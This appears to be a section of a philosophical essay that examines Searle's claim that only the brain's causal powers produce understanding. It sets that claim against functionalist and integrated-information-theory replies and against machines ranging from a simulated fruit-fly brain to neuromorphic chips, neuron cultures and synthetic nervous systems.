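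Searle could accept that human and Martian minds have something in common without accepting that it is a program. Wax candles and electric lamps both give off light, and a physicist can describe the light without mentioning wax or tungsten. But the physicist is describing electromagnetic waves, not a pattern that water pipes could share. Marshall's objection shows that Searle needs to identify the common feature, because otherwise he cannot tell which Martians have minds.

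### What rules out water pipes?

Searle leaves open whether Martians or silicon could have intentionality, but he says stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff to have it "in the first place". If logic excludes no substance in advance, he must be ruling these out on evidence.

Searle left open the possibility of a mind in a silicon chip, but not in a system of water pipes. Ordinary experience can't explain this difference, because in 1980 nobody had found a mind in either. He might say that chips resemble neurons in a relevant way because both use electrical signals, but that would be a reason only if electricity matters to having a mind, which he never claims.

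Searle may instead exclude pipes because of the thought experiment. He imagines pipes organized like a Chinese speaker's brain, judges that they understand nothing, and concludes that water and pipes lack the necessary causal powers. He can't then use that conclusion to support the judgment. Someone who thinks the pipes might understand would reject both.

Margaret Boden objected to this kind of reliance on intuition. She argued that brain proteins are no more obviously suited to producing intentionality than metal and silicon are, and that people's intuitions about what a material can do change as science advances. Before chemists understood photosynthesis, it would not have seemed obvious that a green pigment could help turn air and water into food. Neurons don't look like a likely source of thoughts either. We accept that they produce thoughts because we have evidence about people with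 brains, but we have no comparable evidence about a brain-sized system of pipes.

Searle might be making a reasonable guess that toilet paper lacks a mind, since few kinds of object seem to have one. But he needs more than a guess. He says in the same article that no program is ever enough for intentionality, and he uses the pipes to show that the brain's formal structure can exist without its causal powers. If it is only probable that pipes lack those powers, the example makes his conclusion about the brain simulator probable at best.

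The original room doesn't have this weakness because the man inside has a normal brain. In his 1980 comment, Pylyshyn tried to use this against Searle. He argued that because the man is made of the right kind of stuff but doesn't understand Chinese, the stuff can't be what matters.

This goes too far, because the right material could be necessary for understanding Chinese without being enough for it, as flour is for bread. To understand Chinese, the man's brain would also have to do what a Chinese speaker's brain does, and in the room it does something else. Pylyshyn's point still shows that Searle can't explain understanding just by naming a substance. Searle also has to say what the substance must be doing, and once he does, functionalists will ask whether another substance could do the same.

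### Milk and transubstantiation

Pylyshyn complained that Searle treats intentionality as something the brain secretes, and asked whether researchers should test for it by titrating brain tissue, as chemists do to measure how much of a substance is in a solution. Searle's comparison of intentionality with milk invited such jokes, and Dennett (1980) titled his comment *The milk of human intentionality*. Searle replied that he didn't think intentionality was a fluid. He said mental states are states, processes and events that are both caused by the brain and realized in its structure.

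Searle later called this position biological naturalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants to avoid dualism without reducing consciousness to behavior or to a role in a computation. The entry describes his view sympathetically as a combination of dualism and the theory that mental states are brain states, and unsympathetically as wavering between the two.

Despite its name, biological naturalism doesn't imply that only living things can have minds. It is about how mental states arise in creatures with brains, and Searle allows that Martians or chips might produce them differently. A functionalist can agree that human brains cause human thoughts and that those thoughts occur in the brain, but would add that brains do this because of their organization, which other things could share. So although biological naturalism answers Pylyshyn's joke about secretion, it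 doesn't show which of the brain's properties a simulator would need.

Pylyshyn also pressed Searle to say whether the right stuff is found at the level of groups of cells, single neurons, proteins, atoms or elementary particles. He said that whichever level Searle named, someone could simulate it in the wrong stuff. Searle can reply that a programmer can also simulate stomach acid at any level, and the simulation won't dissolve food. But a chemist can explain why, by saying what acid does to food and why numbers in a computer's memory don't do it. Searle has no similar explanation for neurons. When several commentators asked how the brain produces intentionality, he answered that he didn't know and that apparently nobody else did either.

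The philosopher Richard Rorty thought this ignorance was convenient for Searle. He compared Searle to a Catholic defending transubstantiation, the doctrine that the bread and wine of the Eucharist become the body and blood of Christ while looking and tasting the same. A liberal theologian might say that what matters is the ceremony's role in believers' lives. The traditionalist answers that an Anglican service could play the same role without the bread really changing. Similarly, according to Rorty, Searle insists that a machine could do everything a mind does and still lack the special powers that make something a mind.

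The comparison is unfair to Searle in one respect. People disagree about whether anything happens to the bread, but hardly anyone doubts that brains have something to do with understanding. Anesthetics stop people from following a conversation, and some strokes leave patients unable to understand speech.

Rorty's more serious worry was that however much of the brain scientists modeled, Searle could say they had left out its causal powers. If they modeled neurons, he could say that they had captured only a formal pattern, and he could say the same if they then modeled the proteins inside neurons. Searle does say this about models, since he thinks no computer model duplicates the effects of the process it models. But he thinks a physical device with the right chemistry would have the brain's powers. Researchers could therefore prove him wrong about the chemistry, but only if he first said what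 it was.

### Controlling a body and producing a mind

Dennett agrees with Searle that the brain has remarkable causal powers, but he thinks the ones that matter are those that control behavior. A brain can guide a body through a changing world, recognizing things, making decisions and talking quickly enough to be useful. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett says that, for reasons involving biochemistry, it might be impossible for any electronic digital computer to do this, whatever its program, though he isn't convinced.

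Suppose each neuron uses its enzymes to compute its response to incoming signals. The neuron would then be a tiny computer with molecules for parts. A chip that simulated it would have to calculate what all these molecules were doing, and might run more slowly than the neuron because the chip's own parts are larger than molecules. A program could therefore model the neuron perfectly and still be too slow to replace it.

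Dennett cites an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the 1980s. Supercomputers passed that figure in 2008, but Dennett warns that the estimate could be far too low if molecules do some of the processing. He also reports the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás's objection that even if a neuron's molecules process information quickly, their results spread through the cell too slowly for the neuron to benefit. Dennett considers the whole line of argument inconclusive at best.

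If the argument from speed did succeed, it would support a much weaker conclusion than Searle wants. Enzymes would matter only because they helped the brain work fast, so anything else that worked as fast could replace them. Boden's view that biochemistry matters to psychology only for the functions it supports has a similar consequence. On either view, a brain simulator that performed all these functions quickly enough would have all the causal powers it needed.

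Searle rejects this because he distinguishes the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to connect inputs with outputs. According to Dennett, Searle wrote that a robot could get around in the world successfully and still be a "total zombie", with no mental life. Searle told Dennett in a letter that powers of control "by themselves are irrelevant".

Dennett objects that this makes the crucial power undetectable from outside. If a machine could have all the brain's powers of control without a mind, some people might too. Perhaps left-handed people's brains only imitate the control powers of brains that produce genuine intentionality. We couldn't find out by asking them, because they would give the same answers either way.

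Searle can infer that left-handed people have the causal power without detecting it directly, because their brains contain the same kinds of cells and chemicals as everyone else's, and similar causes usually have similar effects. This is a good reply, but it works only where the material is similar. It can't help him decide about Martians or silicon, the cases he calls empirical.

His example of finding chips in your own head doesn't help much either. Dennett points out that the discovery would settle the question only for you. If scans showed chips in everyone's head, each of us could draw the same conclusion about ourselves, but scans show neurons. And if surgeons put chips in your head to find out, your report afterward would have the same weakness as the reports in the replacement experiments, because you would give it whether or not your experience had changed.

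Dennett uses "behavior" to mean everything that different observers can detect, including events inside the body such as RNA activity, so a difference in brain chemistry would count as behavior. He objects that Searle names no detectable difference, inside or outside the body, that goes with having a mind. Searle can answer that neuroscientists may find one in people, such as a chemical process that always accompanies conscious understanding. But they would still have to find out whether that process itself produces understanding or only helps the brain do something else that produces it.

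Dennett concludes that Searle's real subject is consciousness, and that he never considers whether something could understand without being conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that Searle identifies genuine intentionality with conscious intentionality. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could grant that the water pipes lack the power to produce consciousness and still think that they understand the hamburger story. To rule this out, Searle has to defend the view that understanding requires consciousness, because a claim about the brain's causal powers doesn't establish it.

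### Trying to name the powers

Ringle considered two things Searle might mean by the brain's causal powers, and thought neither would help Searle's argument. One is the brain's connection to the world through the senses and muscles. A camera and motors could give a machine such a connection, and in any case Searle says that a brain in a vat could have the same mental states as he does. The other is the power to produce felt experiences such as pain. This is closer to what Searle has in mind, but Ringle objected that Searle gives no reason to think only living tissue has this power.

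Whitmer tried to be more specific on Searle's behalf. His argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. Having the same causal powers as a human brain is sufficient for having intentional states.
2. Something that uses those powers as a human brain does will have the same intentional states.
3. To have those powers, its parts must be able to work in the same way as the brain's parts, or in an analogous way.
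4. The parts of a human brain act on one another through electrical currents that depend on biochemistry.
5. So something will have the same intentional states as a human brain only if its parts interact electrically in an analogous way.

This argument is invalid because its first two steps give a sufficient condition for intentional states, while its conclusion gives a necessary one. If it were valid, it would exclude water pipes. Eating oranges is enough to prevent scurvy, but it doesn't follow that only people who eat oranges avoid it. Whitmer later accepted this criticism and changed "only if" to "if". The corrected argument gives us a reason to expect a mind in an electrical copy of the brain, but no reason to deny that water pipes could have one.

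Whitmer illustrates his view with a case like Pylyshyn's, in which chips gradually replace all of a brain's neurons. He thinks Searle would accept that the resulting brain keeps its intentional states, because its parts still actually act on one another. Whitmer denies that a program describing the chips would have intentional states, since it would only represent an open or closed circuit with a 1 or a 0.

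He also suspects that his electrical condition is too strict. If chips can replace neurons, he sees no serious harm in allowing parts that interact magnetically or through light. But it is hard to see why light would be acceptable and pulses of water would not. In a hydraulic brain, a change of pressure in one pipe could open the next valve as directly as a current switches on a transistor. Whitmer says that anthills and collections of beer cans can do no more than run a program, but their parts also push and pull on one another. The relaxed condition requires only that the parts affect one another directly in the right pattern. It would exclude the man who turns each valve by hand, but not pipes that work by themselves. Many functionalists could accept this condition, and so could Maudlin, whose argument did not apply to hydraulic brains.

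Functionalists can respond in the same way to most other proposals. If someone says that a certain chemical is necessary for understanding, a functionalist can ask what it does in the brain. If it helps determine how the brain moves from one state to the next, another material might do the same job. If it doesn't, we need some other reason to think understanding depends on it.

The choice they offer isn't quite complete. Stomach acid is essential to digestion because of what it does to food, not because of its place in some pattern of states. A chemical in the brain could likewise have an effect that no other material reproduces and that is part of what understanding is. Searle's view requires something like this. But we can describe what acid does without using the word "digestion", by saying that it helps break proteins into smaller molecules. The only effect Searle names for the brain's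 special powers is that they produce minds.

Searle's most detailed example doesn't suggest that a special chemical is needed either. In his 1980 reply, he explains what happens when he looks at a tree. Light reaches his eyes and sets off sequences of neural firings, some of them in cells that respond to particular visual stimuli. He says the whole set of sequences causes a visual experience, and he thinks the same firings would cause the same experience if there were no tree. Searle means firings in real neurons, and a defender of the brain simulator can't assume that simulated ones would have the same effect. But the only cause he names inside the brain is the sequence of firings, which the simulator was designed to copy.

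## Machines between a simulated brain and a built one

Searle denies that a program copying a brain's neuron firings would understand anything, but he accepts that a man-made machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours would. Many possible machines fall between these two, and engineers have begun to build some of them.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes simulation as coarse-graining, which keeps a real system's mathematical relationships and discards its physical material. Whether a simulated brain could be conscious then depends on whether anything important was discarded. Besides mathematical relationships and material, a machine may share a brain's physical dynamics, meaning that its parts rise and fall in voltage and act on one another much as neurons do.

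| Machine | Formal structure | Physical dynamics | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron equations on an ordinary computer | shared | not shared | not shared |
| chips whose circuits spike | shared | partly shared | not shared |
| a brain with artificial neurons | shared | mostly shared | partly shared |
| living neurons grown on electronics | mostly missing | shared | shared |
| a fully synthetic nervous system | shared | shared | depends on its chemistry |

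### A fly on an ordinary computer

The most complete simulations so far are of small animals. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly walking, grooming and drinking. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the simulated brain has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which researchers traced in electron microscope images of a real fly. The brain model comes from work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Eon connected it to a simulated body, but had not released that part when The Decoder reported the claim.

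Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) identifies the simulated neurons as "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. Each is a number representing a voltage. In a simple version, the program keeps 90 percent of the number at each step and adds the signals from other neurons. If the total reaches 1, the neuron fires and the number resets to 0. When incoming signals add 0.4 at every step, the number goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, and the neuron fires on the third step. When they add only 0.05, the number never gets above 0.5, so the neuron never fires.

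Shiu's team tested the model on feeding and grooming. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the team activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar or water, and the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. Futurism puts the model's accuracy at 95 percent, while Nexithon Technologies puts it at 91. Either figure is impressive for a model built mainly from a wiring diagram, but success with feeding and grooming doesn't show that the model simulates the rest of the brain correctly.

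The model's connections also never change, so according to Nexithon Technologies the simulated fly can't form memories. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, but a map of connections doesn't fill these gaps by itself, and it can't be run as a simulation until somebody adds rules for the neurons.

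Nobody can yet simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker. Researchers have run simulations approaching the human brain in size, but with simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimeter, and that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A simulation can therefore have as many neurons as a person and still not be the brain simulator that Searle's opponents described.

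Searle would give the same answer even if a more detailed program closed these gaps. The computer would still store a value like 0.76 as a string of digits, and nothing in it would charge up and leak as the fly's neuron does.

A functionalist also has reasons to doubt that the present fly model has a mind, because a real fly learns and the model can't, so they differ in organization as well as material. Better models could remove a functionalist's doubt. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, and use "simulation" for one that only has to match the outputs. Searle would call both simulations, but a functionalist could expect an emulation at the right level of detail to have a mind.

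In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) set a stricter condition. A machine must go through the right states whatever its inputs, and those states must be real divisions in the machine that affect how it responds, not groupings an observer has picked out. They don't claim that today's computers meet this condition, but they do claim that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to name a structure it lacks. Searle names only the ability to produce mental states, while defenders of integrated information theory have a more specific answer.

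### Looking at the wiring instead of the program

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory's defenders start from features they find in every experience, such as its unity, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that consciousness is identical to a certain cause-effect structure, in which the parts of a system affect one another so thoroughly that the system cannot be divided without loss. They call their measure of this integration phi.

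Suppose two lamps are wired so that each copies what the other was doing a moment ago. Cutting either wire makes a difference, because one lamp then stops responding to the other. In the toy circuit with two inputs and one output, however, the output never affects the inputs, so blocking all influence in that direction changes nothing. The circuit's phi is therefore zero, whether an engineer makes it from neurons, chips or pipes. The full calculation is far more complicated, but it also depends on the division that makes the least difference.

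A computer's phi depends on its physical parts, which may be connected very differently from the parts of the system it simulates. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four units and a 117-unit computer that simulates it. The computer takes eight steps to simulate each step of the original, and reproduces its sequence of states indefinitely. The four units form a single whole with a high phi for a system of that size. The computer as a whole has no integrated information, and divides into 24 small groups with very little each. A second four-unit system had a very different cause-effect structure from the first, but the computer's structure stayed much the same when it simulated the second.

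This computer is very small, but Marshall and colleagues argue that enlarging it wouldn't help, since everything would still pass through the same few bottlenecks. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behavior, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch compare such a computer to one that simulates a giant star without bending space-time around itself. Searle made a similar comparison with a simulated storm, but Tononi and Koch also explain what they think the computer is missing.

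Integrated information theory supports Searle only in part. If the man in his example turns every valve, all influence passes through him, as it passes through a computer's processor. He also has far more integrated information than the plumbing, and when systems overlap, the theory attributes consciousness only to the one with the most. For the same reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the United States has no consciousness over and above its citizens', and presumably neither does the Chinese gym. But if the water works the valves and the pipes affect one another as neurons do, the theory gives no reason to deny that the system is conscious just because it is made of pipes.

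The theory also conflicts with Maudlin's assumption that experience depends only on the activity at the time. Marshall and colleagues hold that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could fire, but not if someone has disabled it. If they are right, jamming Olympia's idle machinery could make a difference to experience.

The main objection to the theory is that it attributes consciousness to the wrong things. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that some simple networks, called expander graphs, could have a higher phi than a human brain if somebody built them. Tononi agreed and added that a flat grid of logic gates could also have a high phi. He accepted that such a grid would be highly conscious and said we shouldn't trust our intuitions about it.

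Aaronson compared this to a scientist whose new thermometer shows ice as hotter than boiling water. Such a thermometer isn't measuring heat. He also accused Tononi of inconsistency. Tononi counts the cerebellum's low phi in the theory's favor because he takes it as established that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, isn't conscious. But we know only that *our* experience doesn't depend on it. If intuition can't rule out a conscious grid, it also can't rule out that the cerebellum has an experience of its own.

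The theory does better at explaining differences within people. Its defenders predicted that consciousness needs both variety and integration in brain activity, and a test based on that idea distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients well. This is evidence that integration matters for consciousness in brains, but much weaker evidence that integration is enough for consciousness in a grid of logic gates. The theory's conclusions about machines depend on that stronger claim.

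Searle rejected integrated information theory in 2013, objecting that information exists only for an observer and that the theory would leave consciousness "spread over the universe like a thin veneer of jam." Koch and Tononi replied that they use "integrated information" to mean the effects of a system's parts on one another, which need no observer, and that only systems where it reaches a peak are conscious. Their argument is stronger than his. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Searle might have reason to embrace the theory, since it is an attempt to identify which causal powers of the brain are special. But he would have to give up his confidence that pipes are the wrong kind of stuff. The theory is also about consciousness, so it applies to understanding only if understanding requires consciousness, as Searle believes.

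### Chips whose circuits spike

Neuromorphic machines are computers with hardware modeled on nervous systems. In BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, each neuron is an electronic circuit. The circuit's voltage rises when signals arrive, falls between them as charge leaks away, and triggers a pulse when it reaches a threshold. The leak is physical, so no processor has to calculate it. However, the circuits run much faster than biological neurons, and their pulses travel to other circuits as digital messages, so the machine shares only some of a brain's physical dynamics.

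The largest neuromorphic machines are not always the most brain-like. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, can hold up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons on about 140,000 digital cores, or roughly 8,000 per core. Each core updates its neurons' states by calculation, so in this respect the machine resembles many small computers. It doesn't contain a copy of any animal's brain.

Many functionalists would see no important difference between BrainScaleS and an ordinary computer running the same network. Those persuaded by Maudlin's Olympia, who now require each step to help cause the next, could accept either. The leaking charge would matter only if it made the network's organization more accurate.

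Searle's position is harder to work out. He would deny that the network's pattern is enough for understanding, since the man could carry out the same steps with a pencil. But BrainScaleS also has electrical properties that the man's calculation lacks, and Searle considers it an empirical question whether silicon could produce a mind. The machine has something like the brain's pulses of voltage but no neurotransmitters. Searle doesn't say which of these matters, so he has no grounds for a firm answer either way.

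Defenders of integrated information theory also leave the question open, but Marshall and colleagues propose programming a neuromorphic machine, perhaps BrainScaleS, to simulate a small system, and then comparing the cause-effect structures of the two. The machine might have hardly any structure, a rich structure that matches the simulated system's, or a rich structure unrelated to it. If the third result also held for a simulated Chinese speaker, then according to the theory the machine would be conscious while it answered questions about a hamburger, but its experience would have nothing to do with hamburgers.

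### Artificial neurons in a living brain

Some patients already have devices that make real nerve cells fire, such as cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve in place of damaged cells in the ear. But nobody has replaced a large part of a working brain, so the evidence about a patient with that much replaced still comes from thought experiments about gradual replacement.

A functionalist expects the patient's mind to survive if the new parts do the old parts' jobs, while Searle can be confident of this only as long as most of the neurons remain. Under integrated information theory, the outcome depends largely on how the surgeons connect the parts. In *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), defenders of the theory accept that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Surgeons might preserve that structure by replacing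 each lost neuron with its own chip and keeping the same connections.

Suppose they instead replaced a tenth of the brain with one ordinary computer that sent the same signals. The computer would probably not belong to the integrated whole, so part of the patient's experience could disappear without her noticing. She would be in the same position as Chalmers's Joe. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to criticize the theory's rejection of functionalism. The criticism has some force, but like the case of Joe, it shows that the consequence is hard to believe, not that it is impossible.

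Functionalists also need to look inside the replacement, because a giant table of inputs and outputs could send the same signals as the computer. Kanai and Ma originally defined a system's states by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs, which made a complete table equivalent to a brain. They now also ask how disturbing each internal part would affect the others. An engineer could alter one simulated neuron in the computer and watch the effects spread to its simulated neighbors. The table has no neurons to alter, so functionalists have a reason to treat it differently from the computer.

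### Neurons in a dish

Living neurons grown on electronics have a brain's material without most of its organization, the reverse of the simulated fly. In 2022, researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported growing about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. Some electrodes signaled the position of the ball in a simplified game of Pong, and the neurons' activity elsewhere on the grid moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Rallies became longer over time. In 2025, the company began selling the CL1, a device based on this work.

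Unlike the fly model, the culture has real synapses, real neurotransmitters and connections that change with experience. It doesn't have a body, the anatomy of a brain or any history of dealing with the world. The researchers described the cultures as sentient, and other neuroscientists objected. Longer rallies show that the neurons adapted to the signals, but a thermostat also responds usefully to signals, and few people agree with McCarthy that thermostats have beliefs.

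Searle's argument about programs doesn't apply to the culture, because the culture isn't following a program. Being made of the right material doesn't show that it understands, since Searle says only that a biological structure produces understanding "under certain conditions". He credits animals with mental states because they are made of material similar to ours and because we can't make sense of their behavior otherwise. Only the first reason applies to the culture, since we can describe how it moves a paddle without mentioning beliefs or wishes. Searle doesn't explain what to conclude when only one of the reasons applies.

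A functionalist can more easily deny that the culture understands Pong, because the culture has no states that play the roles of knowing what a ball is, expecting it to bounce or wanting to win. A functionalist would need to know more about the culture's organization to say whether it has some simpler experience.

Integrated information theory also makes the neurons' arrangement more important than their number. Marshall and colleagues point out that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet people don't need it to be conscious. They attribute this to its separate modules, which process signals mostly in one direction. Neurons in a dish may form loops, so a culture could have some integrated information. Calculating how much requires the probability of moving from each possible state to every other. If each of 800,000 neurons is either firing or silent, the culture has 2^800,000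 possible states, a number with about 240,000 digits, so nobody could go through them all.

### A synthetic nervous system

Searle is sure that a man-made machine could think if it had "neurons with axons and dendrites, and all the rest of it." A neuron sends signals through its axon and receives them through its dendrites. If engineers assembled such a nervous system from the same molecules as ours, it would be a duplicate, and its artificial origin would make no difference. Functionalists would agree because it would have the same organization as ours, and defenders of integrated information theory would agree because it would have the same cause-effect structure.

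If engineers kept every branch and connection of the brain but used a different chemistry, a functionalist would still expect a mind, and so would a defender of integrated information theory if the causal structure survived the change. But Searle would return to his comparison with photosynthesis and call it an empirical question. He would presumably be more hopeful about synthetic cells that exchange chemicals than about transistors, but he has stated no reason to be, since an unfamiliar chemical could lack the brain's causal powers just as silicon could.

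### How far Searle's criterion reaches

The machines between the simulated fly and the duplicate don't fit on a single scale, though Searle's phrase "sufficiently like ours" suggests one. BrainScaleS has more of a brain's physical dynamics than an ordinary computer does but none of a brain's material, while the culture has the material but almost none of the organization. Which is more like a brain depends on which properties we compare, and Searle doesn't know which ones matter for producing a mind.

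Searle's criterion is clearest when applied to the neuron equations. He says that running them won't make a computer understand anything. Strictly speaking, this claim is only about the program, and it leaves open whether the machine has a mind for some other reason.

Searle can give a definite answer about the machine itself only for the duplicate. For the spiking chips, the patient with many artificial neurons, the culture and the synthetic brain with a new chemistry, he can say only that they have minds if they have the necessary causal powers. To find out whether they do, researchers would need an explanation of how brains produce understanding, which he admits nobody has.
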